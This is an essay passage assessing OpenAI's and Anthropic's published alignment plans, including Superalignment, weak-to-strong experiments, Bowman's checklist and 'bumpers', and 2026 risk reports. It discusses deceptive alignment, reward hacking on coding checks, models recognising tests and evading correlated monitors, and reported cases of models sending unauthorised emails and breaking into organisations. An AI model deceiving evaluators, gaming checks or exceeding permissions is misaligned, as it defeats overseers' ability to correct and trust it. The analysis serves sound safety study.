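MIRI's December 2022 post praised OpenAI for publishing a plan but rejected its method, which Rob Bensinger described as a variant of using relatively unaligned AI to align AI. The post also challenged Anthropic and DeepMind, and it asked readers to write down their own objections to OpenAI's plan before Yudkowsky and Soares published theirs. The two hoped to learn whether people could find the flaws without MIRI, so the post asked readers to say if they had heard an argument from MIRI staff.

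One reply argued that deceptive alignment would defeat the first two pillars, human feedback and AI help in judging behaviour. Developers choose between models by their behaviour, so neither pillar can favour an aligned model once models are intelligent enough to pretend to be aligned.

Another respondent worried that the assistants might not be thorough enough as critics. A critic protects people only if it raises every serious objection, since a model in training can learn to exploit whatever its critic overlooks. Developers can teach a critic to be thorough on tasks where they already know all the flaws, but they don't know all the flaws on the tasks that matter most.

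Leike answered some of this in the optimistic essay he linked under the challenge. He proposed to keep supervising a model after release, detect when it meets new conditions, and retrain it when it misbehaves. He thought this would turn inner misalignment into an evaluation problem, which OpenAI had to solve anyway. But he conceded that the model must avoid unsafe actions in the meantime. A model that waits to misbehave until nobody can retrain it would defeat this method, and OpenAI had no other answer to the first critical try.

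The most detailed reply complained that OpenAI had published a meta-plan. Its author summarised the plan as admitting that alignment seems hard, building an AI to make people smarter, and then trying again. OpenAI called interpretability important, but nothing in the three pillars would have to change if there were no interpretability research, which the author compared to a mathematical proof in which you can't find the step that uses one of the assumptions. The author also asked what OpenAI would do with an aligned AGI, since the post did not say how such a system would prevent other developers from building a dangerous one.

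"Meta-plan" is an accurate description, and OpenAI was fairly open about this. A meta-plan can still be reasonable, as when a patient with an unknown illness plans to see a specialist. That plan works only if the patient can recognise a competent specialist and survives until the appointment. OpenAI had an argument that it could meet the first requirement, but for the second it had only the hope that its models would become useful before they became dangerous.

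### Whether it would speed up the danger too

An AI that can do alignment research can probably do other machine learning research as well. Suppose alignment needs six more years of work and dangerous AI is four years away. If an assistant tripled the speed of both kinds of research, alignment would take two years and dangerous AI would arrive in sixteen months. Alignment would be finished in time only if the assistant sped it up at least one and a half times as much as it sped up capabilities research.

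Leike acknowledged much of this problem, since most of his team's daily work was ordinary machine learning. But he argued that other people would automate machine learning research as soon as they could, whatever his team did. He also argued that automation would let a company improve its alignment by moving computing power to it, which he thought was much easier to ask for than that colleagues stop work they were excited about. He also cited estimates that the computing power used in AI had doubled every 3.4 months, while efficiency had doubled only every 16 months. These estimates suggested that automating research would speed up capabilities less than people feared, but he doubted that the trend would last and gave the argument little weight.

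Leike's point about computing power is his strongest, but it assumes that the company's leaders will move chips to alignment work. He trusted that anyone building AGI would want it to be aligned with them. That is probably true, but leaders who wrongly believe that their system is already aligned have no reason to put more resources into alignment, and a deceptive system would encourage that belief.

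In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith argues that the difficulty of evaluation can also slow the automation of capabilities research, which gives companies a commercial reason to solve the problem. But he adds that the solution might come too late, after rapid progress has used up the time alignment research needed.

### Its strongest and weakest tests

The approach does best on the first two of the six tests. OpenAI wrote its plan down and published it. The plan has a clear aim and candidly lists, as limitations, most of the assumptions it depends on. The main assumption it leaves out is that OpenAI would hold back its next model for as long as it took to align the current one.

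That omission explains why the approach does worst on the fourth, fifth and sixth tests. Leike and his colleagues said which discoveries would be bad news, but not how OpenAI would look for them or what it would do if it made them. They did not say who would stop the work if an assistant turned out to be too dangerous to use. They also did not explain how to deal with a careless competitor, beyond hoping that every developer would adopt the best alignment techniques. The commenter who replied in detail under Bensinger's post guessed that OpenAI's leaders had never endorsed the approach as a strategy, and that it belonged to an alignment team with no power over the rest of the company. The only commitment in OpenAI's post is to share alignment research openly when it is safe.

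## OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2023 to 2024

In July 2023, eleven months after publishing its approach to alignment research, OpenAI set up a team to carry it out. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, set a goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, within four years. Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, made this his main research and led the team with Leike. His role partly answered the suspicion that the 2022 approach belonged to a team with no power over the rest of the company.

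In "Introducing Superalignment", its July 2023 announcement of the team, OpenAI wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction, and that the company had no way of controlling it. The team aimed at superintelligence instead of AGI because OpenAI didn't know how fast the technology would develop and preferred the harder target.

Their method was still to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level, run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align stronger and stronger systems. To align the first one, they planned three steps:

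1. Develop a training method that works on tasks people can't easily judge. AI systems would help with the judging, and the team would study how models extend what they learn from supervised tasks to unsupervised ones.
2. Validate the resulting model by automating the search for bad behaviour and for suspicious internal workings.
3. Stress-test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and checking that the methods detect them.

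The first step mostly restates the 2022 approach. The second takes up robustness and interpretability, which OpenAI had admitted neglecting. The third was a real addition because it could reveal failures in OpenAI's methods before anyone relied on them. Leike and Sutskever said that success would mean convincing the machine learning and safety communities, with evidence and arguments, that the problem was solved. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", over four years.

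### What the automated researcher would do

Leike explained the plan that month to the podcast host Daniel Filan, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. He expected AI to take over one kind of task after another, rather than replace his colleagues one by one, while people concentrated on whatever was left. He wanted to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, because the work left to people limits the team's output. If people still do 1% of the work at their old speed, output can grow at most a hundredfold, however fast the AI is. If they still do 10%, it can grow at most tenfold.

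He separated ordinary machine learning work, such as writing experiments, running them and reading the results, from work specific to alignment, such as deciding which experiments would improve scalable oversight or what to do next after finishing a paper. He expected the rest of the industry to automate the ordinary work anyway. His team's job was to automate the alignment work, including the choice of research directions. In 2022 he had been more reluctant to hand over the choice of problems than any other task, so the new plan needed much better evidence of alignment.

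Filan doubted that an automated alignment researcher could be safe, since it would have to be creative, plan towards a goal and understand misalignment very well. He wondered what problems would remain for it to solve if OpenAI could already align a system like that. Leike again said that the system would not need long-term goals, because developers could give it small tasks, such as suggesting experiments to follow a particular paper, and combine the results. They could describe the larger aim in the instructions and train the system on whether people thought its suggestions looked good, without waiting years to see how the research turned out. This might make the system less capable than training on final results would, but it doesn't have to compete with anyone's product. The plan still relies on the disputed claim that people can recognise a good research direction when they see one,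 as the 2022 approach did.

Leike expected the first automated researcher to work on aligning a better version of itself, which would do the same in turn. He thought aligning a system far smarter than people would take quite different methods, perhaps with mathematical guarantees. He said nobody knew what those methods would look like, so the plan, though fairly specific about its first stage, had almost no detail about its last.

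Leike gave Filan a rough timetable in which the team would know by mid-2025 which techniques could align the automated researcher, and would have mostly finished building it by mid-2026. He said that if AI progress was slower, no model would be good enough to do the work, but the problem would also be less urgent. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, had not been smart enough to help much. Filan asked what would happen if the capabilities arrived on time and the alignment methods did not. Leike said that OpenAI would have to tell the public, and that the next step would depend on whether it could get more time or should change its approach. He did not say that OpenAI would stop building more capable models.

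Leike put the chance that some version of the plan would align superintelligence at 85%, up from about 60% a year earlier. Filan mentioned a play-money prediction market that put the team's chance of success at 15%. Leike pointed out that the market was about succeeding within four years, which is harder.

### How OpenAI would decide to trust it

The team's main problem was telling a model that was trying to help with alignment from one that was pretending to, since the two might behave identically. Leike separated training methods from validation methods, which developers hold back from training because they learn little from a model passing a test it was trained on.

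Interpretability could serve as one such check. Leike thought it neither necessary nor sufficient for alignment and said it had not yet produced a decisive result on language models, but he considered any real insight into a model valuable. Another check was to train two models by different methods, such as scalable oversight and generalisation from easy tasks, and have each examine the other's answers. Because the models would be separate attempts at the problem, disagreement between them would be a warning.

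Developers would test their checks by deliberately training misaligned models. They would give a model a harmless secret goal, such as persuading someone to say a catchphrase or running a computer command that does nothing, and train it to hide this. Then they would see whether their methods detected it, and how much help the model had needed to lie consistently. Leike compared this to hiring someone to test a building's security by getting inside and shaking your hand. He wouldn't train a model to copy itself out of the company, because it might succeed.

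Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of being deceptive before any testing. The checks catch 90% of models deliberately trained to deceive and never flag an honest one. If they catch accidentally deceptive models at the same rate, a model that passes has about a 2.4% chance of being deceptive. If accidental deception is harder to detect and the checks catch only 30% of those models, the chance is about 15%. The developers would believe the lower figure in both cases, so the deliberately trained models have to closely resemble accidentally deceptive ones, and nobody had seen one of those to copy.

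Leike's greatest worry was similar. He said he was less concerned that models wouldn't be aligned enough than that nobody would know how aligned they were. He thought no company would release a model that everybody agreed was unsafe. He was more afraid of a situation where a model was probably fine but a few experts were still worried, and each week of delay cost the company something like a billion dollars.

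### Weak models supervising strong ones

The team's main experiment concerned the first of the three steps. Nobody can yet observe people supervising superintelligence, so in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) had a small model supervise a large one by labeling its training data. The large model might copy the small one's mistakes, or it might already be able to do the task and need the labels only to learn which task to do.

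The researchers first trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. They then trained the large model on those labels. Finally they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to estimate the best it could do. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (best score − supervisor's score)

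If the supervisor gets 60% right, the student 75%, and the copy trained on correct answers 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that reproduced every mistake would get 60% and recover none of it. This lets researchers study ARC's question about the vault through measurement. The student that copies its supervisor corresponds to the human simulator.

Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on 22 text classification datasets, chess puzzles, and OpenAI's data for training ChatGPT's reward models. The largest model was trained with about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest.

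| Task | Gap recovered with simple training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| Text classification | About half, when a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 | An auxiliary confidence loss, to nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the two models were closer in size | Going through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | First training the student to predict the text of the answers, without the ratings, for 10 to 20 points more |

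Ordinary training penalises the student whenever its answer differs from the supervisor's label. The confidence loss makes a small change to this objective, adding a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer, even against the label. Suppose the supervisor labels a hostile film review friendly, while the student gives an 80% probability that it is hostile. The label pushes the student towards the mistake, and the extra term pushes it back. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped less, and sometimes made results worse, when the two models were close in size. It also depends on the student's own predictions being mostly right, because it would reinforce a confident mistake in the same way.

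On the text problems, GPT-4 trained by a GPT-2-level supervisor performed close to the level of GPT-3.5, which is impressive given how weak the supervisor was. But the results were worst on reward modelling, which matters most for OpenAI's plan because reward models supply the training signal in RLHF. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further advances.

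The researchers also found that when the gap between the models was large, the student often improved at first and then got worse as it learned its supervisor's mistakes, sometimes before it had gone through the training data once. Stopping training at the best point would have helped, but the researchers had to use the correct answers to find that point, and humans supervising a superintelligence wouldn't have those answers.

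Burns and colleagues acknowledge two differences between the experiment and the real problem, both of which may make the results look too good. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so they could easily copy human mistakes. The models in the experiment had not specifically learned to imitate smaller models, and larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors. Second, people had probably already written down much of the knowledge being tested, and the large models had been trained on it. Nobody will have written down superhuman knowledge, so it may be harder to get out of a model. As a first check, they used AlexNet, an older image classifier, to supervise a stronger image model whose original training used no labels, and the student still did much better than its supervisor.

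The experiment also gave the student no reason to hide what it knew. The results therefore apply more to raters who make mistakes than to deceptive alignment, which the second and third steps were supposed to handle. Burns and colleagues called their methods proofs of concept and didn't recommend using them in practice. OpenAI also funded outside research. One of its grants, Superalignment Fast, partly supported *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024).

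### How the team ended

In November 2023, a month before that experiment appeared, OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled and Altman returned within days. Sutskever said he regretted his part in it, left the board, and never came back to work, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). His departure became official in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team, ten months into its planned four years, and moving them elsewhere in the company. Goldman and Kahn (2024) cite a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would fold the team's work into its broader research.

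Leike explained his resignation in public posts quoted by BTW Media. He wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities, until they reached a "breaking point". He also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed.

Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it had never received anything close to the promised 20%. They said it got a much smaller share in the company's quarterly budget, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. One said the shortage had prevented the team's more ambitious research. Five said the team's trouble getting chips grew worse after the fight over Altman, when it lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share, but one said the trouble had been there from the start.

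Kahn's six sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, but they agreed on the main point, and Leike had complained about computing power under his own name. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike in a reply to his posts and said the company had to keep raising its safety work to match each new model. As Kahn reported it, their reply did not address the 20%. Two years later the New Yorker put the team's share of computing power at about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware, according to a summary by Tech Brew.

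The wording of the promise made it hard to prove that anybody had broken it. Leike told Filan that "secured to date" covered all the computing power that OpenAI had or had already ordered in July 2023. SiliconANGLE (2023) understood the promise as a fifth of everything that would become available during the four years. Inside the company, one of Kahn's sources said, nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% in each year, 5% in each year, or very little until the last year. Suppose that OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips, and that its supply then doubled every year:

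| Reading of the promise | Chips in year 1 | Chips in year 4 | Total chip-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 chips in every year | 20,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| 5% of the 2023 chips in every year | 5,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| 1% of the 2023 chips for three years, then 17% | 1,000 | 17,000 | 20,000 |
| 20% of all the chips available in each year | 20,000 | 160,000 | 300,000 |

With these invented numbers, the highest total is fifteen times the lowest. Under the third reading, a company could give the team 1% of its chips for three years and still keep the promise. Nobody has reported that OpenAI meant this, and it would have fit the timetable poorly, because the techniques had to be ready after two years. Leike and Sutskever had also promised the computing power to the problem of aligning superintelligence and expected other teams to contribute. OpenAI might therefore have counted those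 teams' work too, and it gave outsiders no way to check.

### What came afterwards

After Leike left, Altman and Brockman described an approach with rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop" on the models OpenAI was then building, and less theoretical work on controlling much stronger ones. This is a defensible way to do safety research, and close to Rohin Shah's method of fixing current problems and forecasting the next few models. But it gives up the Superalignment team's distinctive aim of preparing for problems before any model had them.

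Many of the people who might have continued that preparation also left. Leike joined Anthropic, and Sutskever founded a new company, Safe Superintelligence. By late August 2024, according to Fortune (2024), Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Jeffrey Wu and the cofounder John Schulman had left too. By then, OpenAI had lost all three people who signed the 2022 approach and at least five of the twelve who wrote up the weak-to-strong experiment.

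In September 2024 OpenAI formed a small Mission Alignment team to explain and promote the company's mission, not to research the control of superintelligence. It disbanded the team in February 2026. OpenAI continued its alignment research and its work on automating research in general, and in 2026 it paused some of its training over safety concerns, but the Superalignment team had no direct successor. According to Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker's article that spring, Altman said his "vibes" didn't match much of traditional AI safety, and that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

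### The plan and the company

OpenAI disbanded the team before any experiment could show whether an automated alignment researcher was possible or whether the validation methods would catch a deceptive model, so the team's end is little evidence about whether its plan was sound. The published results were mixed. Weak supervision worked surprisingly well on text problems but poorly on reward modelling, and the researchers knew of reasons why both results might be too optimistic. The plan still did not say how to deal with a careless competitor, or what would happen to OpenAI's more capable models if alignment fell behind. But it was better than the 2022 approach, mainly because it included a way to discover that its own methods had failed.

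OpenAI did not carry out the plan, so it fails both the fifth and sixth tests.

The fifth question is whether the organisation could follow the plan under competition. Leike told Filan that OpenAI had not promised a larger share than 20% because it would then have been doubtful whether the company could still train leading models. So OpenAI had supposedly chosen an amount it could give up while staying competitive. If Kahn's sources are right, it did not provide even that, at a time when ChatGPT had become a big product and the company needed chips to run it and to train its successors.

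The sixth question is whether anything bound the company to the plan. The promise of computing power had no agreed unit of measurement, no schedule, and no outsider to confirm that the chips had arrived. The managers who divided up the chips every quarter could refuse the team's requests without publicly breaking the promise. The team's best protection was Sutskever's standing with his colleagues, which he lost in a dispute about something else. OpenAI could have written down how many chip-hours the team would get each quarter, let an outside auditor publish the total, and required a board vote to cut it. These rules would have taken nothing from the company beyond the computing power it had already promised.

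## Anthropic's Core Views and its later plans

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In March 2023, three months after MIRI challenged it to publish a plan, the company explained its strategy in an official statement, *Core views on AI safety*. Jan Leike joined later, after leaving OpenAI. The Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman has since written two essays that describe in much more detail what the company would have to do, but both give his own opinions.

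### Why Anthropic expected rapid progress

Several of Anthropic's founders had worked on scaling laws, which showed that models improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them on more data. By 2023 they had seen models overcome some of the expected obstacles, such as logical reasoning and handling images as well as text. In a footnote, Anthropic estimated that training GPT-3 took about 250 times as much computing power as GPT-2, and that the best models of 2023 took about 50 times as much as GPT-3. It expected a further thousandfold increase within five years. Many of its staff felt that this could bring human-level performance on most tasks. The company called this an intuition, admitted that working on AI might have biased its judgment, and claimed only that the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade was greater than 10%.

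Core Views gave two reasons to worry. One was alignment, which it compared to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice can't spot a grandmaster's. The other was that rapid AI progress would disrupt jobs and the balance of power between countries, and could start races that push companies to release untrustworthy systems.

Anthropic concluded that it had to build leading models because some dangers might appear only in systems close to human level, and methods such as debate work only on large models. It conceded that research done for safety could speed up the arrival of dangerous AI, and described the choice as a balancing act.

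### Three scenarios

Anthropic described three scenarios for how hard alignment might be and said what it would do in each, without claiming to know which was true.

| Scenario | What would be true | What Anthropic would do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing methods such as RLHF are already largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption | Speed up beneficial uses, and perhaps help policymakers deal with the disruption |
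| Intermediate | Catastrophe is possible, but enough scientific and engineering work can prevent it | Find safe ways to train powerful systems and spread them to others |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people | Collect evidence that safety methods can't prevent catastrophe, and raise the alarm so that the world's institutions stop dangerous AI |

There was also a "near-pessimistic" variant, in which people would halt AI progress while they worked on safety.

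Anthropic intended its research to be useful in all three scenarios. Some of it develops training methods, including Constitutional AI, in which a model judges and corrects its own answers by a written list of principles. Other work looks for faults in those methods. If alignment proved easy, the new methods would matter most. If it proved nearly impossible, the company would need the fault-finding work to make a strong case for stopping.

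Two of the projects directly concern difficulties that Yudkowsky listed. In process-oriented learning, developers reward a model for steps that experts can follow and approve, rather than for the final result. This should prevent it from earning rewards for successes that nobody understands, though Anthropic expected the method to work only up to somewhat beyond human ability. The company also planned to train deception into small, harmless models to study how it develops, and to forecast when it might appear in large ones.

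### Whether a portfolio is a plan

Anthropic called this a portfolio approach. A company can fund interpretability and debate at the same time, but whether to train the next, more powerful model is a single decision, and the scenarios call for opposite answers. In the optimistic scenario Anthropic should go ahead, and in the pessimistic one, by its own account, very advanced AI must not be built at all. The portfolio can guide research spending even if Anthropic doesn't know which scenario it is in, but it can't guide the training decision unless the company has some way of finding out.

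Anthropic wrote that if its safety methods kept failing, that would suggest the pessimistic scenario. If they seemed to succeed, interpretability might show whether the model was aligned or only pretending to be. Anthropic admitted that a deceptive model and an aligned one might both pass very hard tests, and that telling them apart seemed nearly impossible by other methods and "merely very difficult" by interpretability.

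Suppose someone gives the optimistic scenario a 30% chance, the intermediate one 50% and the pessimistic one 20%. A new model then passes every behavioural test, which had a 95% chance of happening in the optimistic scenario, 60% in the intermediate one, and 95% in the pessimistic one, where the model can pretend to be aligned. The optimistic scenario rises to 37% and the pessimistic one to 25%. If interpretability tools that would catch a pretending model half the time then find nothing, the pessimistic scenario falls to 14%. Passing behavioural tests can therefore raise the estimated chance of the worst case, and the strategy depends heavily on interpretability tools, which hardly worked on large models in 2023.

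Anthropic wrote that warnings might be sudden and hard to spot, so it would assume that it could be in a pessimistic scenario until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. But it gave no test or threshold for deciding which scenario it was in. It didn't say how many failed methods would be enough, what interpretability would have to show, or who would decide.

Anthropic would probably have answered that it couldn't know these things yet. It wrote that "planning is indispensable, but plans are useless", and treated its current projects as short-term bets. That is close to Christiano's view, and it is a fair reason not to commit to a method, but a weaker one for leaving out the conditions for stopping, because a company can revise those as it learns. Bensinger and his colleagues had asked for plans that state what a company would do under each possible answer. *Core views* does this but doesn't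 explain how the company would find the answer, so it passes the first of the six tests and fails the fourth. Anthropic promised to make commitments soon about capability thresholds, and these became its Responsible Scaling Policy.

### Bowman's checklist

Bowman, who leads a technical safety group at Anthropic, published *The Checklist* in September 2024 with the company's permission. He wrote that nothing in it was a firm commitment by Anthropic and that most people there would disagree with at least a few major points. It covers what a developer must do before, during and after the arrival of transformative AI, which he defines as AI that could replace a person in any job that can be done remotely, including AI research. He thought that such AI, if possible, would probably arrive by 2030, and that much more capable systems might follow within months or years.

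The first chapter, "Preparation", is by far the longest. Its top priority is perhaps staying near the front of AI development, because Bowman thinks a company that falls behind loses most of its chance to contribute. Developers must also largely solve alignment for the first transformative systems, mainly through scalable oversight. He does not ask for perfection, because people would not yet trust these systems with the most important decisions and would probably catch misbehaviour before it became a global catastrophe.

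In case alignment fails, the developer adds safeguards that would prevent serious harm even if the system tried to cause it. Automated monitors check its outputs, people review samples, and researchers build toy misaligned systems to test whether those systems can get past the defences. Bowman thought this work might be as important as alignment research for the time being, because its progress is easier to measure.

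Much of the rest concerns proof and accountability. The developer prepares safety cases, a separate team attacks them, and the board gives final approval. Bowman also proposed the "LeCun Test", named after Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist who dismisses most fears about AGI. Anthropic's scaling policy would pass if another company could adopt it, put a sceptic like LeCun in charge of it, and still behave safely or at least fail in obvious ways. Bowman doubted that the policy could pass unless respected outside organisations judged the safety cases, and he called the lack of such organisations the most urgent problem that the company couldn't fix itself. He also wanted Anthropic to prepare its finances and morale for a pause of unknown length. In 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause on its own.

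In the second chapter, "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework", Anthropic's AI systems are roughly as good as human experts and do much of the work, while people can still loosely follow what they do. Security must now withstand attacks by the most capable governments, because a stolen model would be one of the most valuable objects in the world. Staff must retest the models after every significant advance, and some models may recognise the tests and try to influence the results. By the end of the chapter, developers must have "fully, perfectly" solved either the core challenges of alignment or a related problem that is almost as hard, such as corrigibility.

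The list has no items for the third chapter, in which AI is broadly superhuman. Bowman expected that the company would have made most of its important decisions by then, and that large mistakes would be irreversible. If it still had big decisions to make, he thought it should try to hand them to institutions with the democratic legitimacy and wisdom to make them well.

The first critical try therefore comes at or before the end of the second chapter. At that point the standard for alignment rises from "quite a good job" to perfection, and Bowman explains how to meet it in a single paragraph that relies on automated researchers. One critic compared the checklist to a joke business plan whose middle step is a row of question marks. Another reader pointed out that Bowman hadn't named any concrete research that might produce a perfect solution, and thought the few plausible candidates would probably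 fail. This reader would stop at systems about as good as top human experts, make those trustworthy enough to rely on, and delay anything far more capable, perhaps for five years or more. A sympathetic reader accepted that the checklist was incomplete but thought others could turn it into a working plan.

The criticism is fair, though Bowman only promised a list of goals. He does improve on *Core views* by ordering the goals and tying each to a stage of capability, so an outsider can see which ones a company has missed. The reader who wanted a delay also doubted that Anthropic's board would be an independent check, because the company's leaders could probably persuade it. Bowman was more optimistic about the board, but he too wanted outside judges.

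### Catching misalignment instead of preventing it

Bowman's *Putting up Bumpers*, published on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog in 2025, answered part of the question he had left open. He again wrote that the opinions were his own, but added that the idea had already motivated major parts of the company's safety research. The title refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. He doubted that anyone would understand alignment well enough in time to predict whether a particular training run would work, so he proposed accepting that a first attempt at AGI may be misaligned and focusing on detecting any misalignment.

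He bets that after a fairly small number of attempts, the developer will get a model that shows no signs of misalignment, and that such a model will very probably be aligned. Both bets apply only to early AGI, with roughly the abilities of human experts.

Suppose a company trains a model to write software and rewards it whenever its code passes automatic checks. Some of these checks are careless and try only three inputs. The model learns to write code that returns the right answers for those three and does nothing else. Bowman's method would then go as follows:

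1. The company audits the model in several ways. Auditors give it jobs with extra hidden checks, read its written reasoning, and use interpretability tools to look inside it. The code fails the hidden checks.
2. Researchers search for the cause. They compare copies of the model saved at different stages and find that the habit began after one batch of badly designed tasks.
3. They return to the copy saved before that batch, repair the tasks and train the model again.
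4. The new model passes the audit, so the company releases it gradually and keeps monitoring it. If a monitor catches a new trick, the researchers go back to step 2.

Something like this happened with Claude 3.7. Auditors found a partly trained version gaming its coding tasks, and the developers reduced the problem by adjusting the training but didn't eliminate it. Bowman admits that the finished model could still be frustrating because it looked for shortcuts, and that Anthropic judged it worth releasing anyway. The fault was mild and the decision reasonable, but the case shows that a company can release a model without fully fixing a problem its bumpers caught.

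The problem is much worse if the failure also disables the checks. Suppose the careless tasks taught the model a more general lesson, to detect when it is being graded and satisfy the grader. It will then recognise the hidden checks and write honest code for them. If the company uses an earlier model from the same training as an auditor, that model may treat the shortcuts as normal. Several checks that look independent will then have failed because of the same fault they were supposed to find.

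Suppose a company has six checks, each of which catches a misaligned model 70% of the time and never flags an aligned one. If the checks work independently, a misaligned model passes all six only about once in 1,400 attempts. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that some shared cause makes all six miss a misaligned model at once. The company retrains until a model passes, and each retraining is a fresh attempt. The table gives the chance that the model it accepts is misaligned.

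| Chance that each attempt is aligned | Checks fail independently | 10% chance that all fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | less than 0.01% | 1% |
| 50% | 0.07% | 9% |
| 10% | 0.7% | 48% |

Adding more checks of the same kind would hardly change the last column. In the bottom row the company needs about five attempts on average, and each one is another chance for a misaligned model to go undetected. Bowman calls this selection pressure against the bumpers, and he concedes that its strength depends on how likely misalignment was initially. He thought that a company with excellent versions of all its checks might plausibly repeat the loop thousands of times, while a company with only two or three checks might fail after a handful of attempts.

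He had several answers to the objection that a deceptive system would defeat all the checks together. A model of roughly human ability would have to plan harm without leaving a trace in its internal workings or its written reasoning, and distinguish every real opportunity to do harm from many fake ones. He expected that no such model could evade half a dozen good checks at once. He also wanted researchers who know all the checks to build a misaligned model that tries to get past them. If they succeed, the company learns that its checks are inadequate. He granted that failure would be only indirect evidence of safety, because the researchers can try only a few of the possible misaligned models.

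In a note, he lists findings that should make a company distrust the checks. For example, interpretability tools might show a model reasoning carefully about how to evade behavioural tests, or they might find nothing wrong with a model that misbehaves in a test designed to tempt it. A model might also wait to misbehave until it sees evidence that testers can't fake, such as the solution to a famous unsolved code-breaking problem.

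*Putting up Bumpers* answers the fourth test better than any plan so far, because Bowman says how the company might notice that its own method had stopped working. He says that if training keeps failing in consistent ways, the company should change its plans and explain as well as it can why alignment looks intractable. *Core views* gave no procedure for this decision, though Bowman doesn't say how many failures should prompt it. He acknowledges that the approach largely gives up on principled, highly confident arguments for safety. It also fails the fifth test unless rivals and regulators allow enough time for all the retraining. He expects both of his bets to start failing for systems well beyond human experts, and he hopes that aligned early AGI will help with those systems.

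### What Anthropic reported in 2026

In 2026 a participant in an online discussion of Yudkowsky's list described Anthropic's plan as throwing "the kitchen sink" of its methods at its models and hoping they would be enough. The participant complained that, according to the company's own reports, justified confidence in its models' alignment was falling. Anthropic's checks depended heavily on models being unable to hide misalignment, the participant argued, and the models were getting better at hiding it faster than the checks were improving.

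Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on tests and risks, with each new model, and a wider risk report every few months. Both rate the risk of serious harm from misalignment in words. NDTV reported that the rating for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was "very low but not negligible", although the model had occasionally sent unauthorised emails to complete a task. In April, in *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model, as very low but higher than for earlier models. Three days later it revised the report to clarify that one conclusion covered only failures like those already found in the model, not all future alignment risks, and that its staff had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system.

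The risk rating stayed at "very low" into the summer. The summary of the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of one model, gave it as "low" until Anthropic (2026) corrected it on 25 June to match the body of the text. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated the risk very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. In late July, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties.

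Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in August, after disclosing on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited such incidents as the reason and said it didn't plan to release a stronger internal model, "Model 2", but was not slowing development in general. The September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to increased uncertainty after the incidents.

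This largely supports the complaint. A risk rating can rise just because a model can do more damage, but here the company said that it had become less sure. Its confidence did not decline continuously, though. The rating was still "low" in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 later that month. It was also "low" in November for Mythos 5.2, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, often a critic of the company, tentatively agreed with it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The scale is also so coarse that confidence could fall a good deal without changing the rating.

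Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August concludes that a severe, pervasive misalignment the company doesn't know about is "very unlikely" in its models. Anthropic judges that its experience with earlier models and its alignment tests each make such misalignment "unlikely", while its experiments with deliberately bad training and its review of how it trained the current models each make it only "somewhat unlikely". Together, the four arguments could justify the stronger conclusion if they were independent. But experience with earlier models is reassuring only if the tests would have exposed a misaligned one, so it can fail for the same reason as the current tests. The report lists as a limitation that models may have stronger hidden abilities, or recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes.

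Mythos Preview had already shown that these worries were practical. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, interpretability tools found that the model suspected a test without writing the suspicion down. This supports Bowman's approach fairly well, since the tools detected something that reading the model's written reasoning would have missed. But it also weakens the behavioural tests themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, drew a related lesson in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The earlier bumpers, including a 24-hour review meant to precede wider internal use, missed the most concerning behaviour, which came to light only when staff were using the model inside the company under monitoring.

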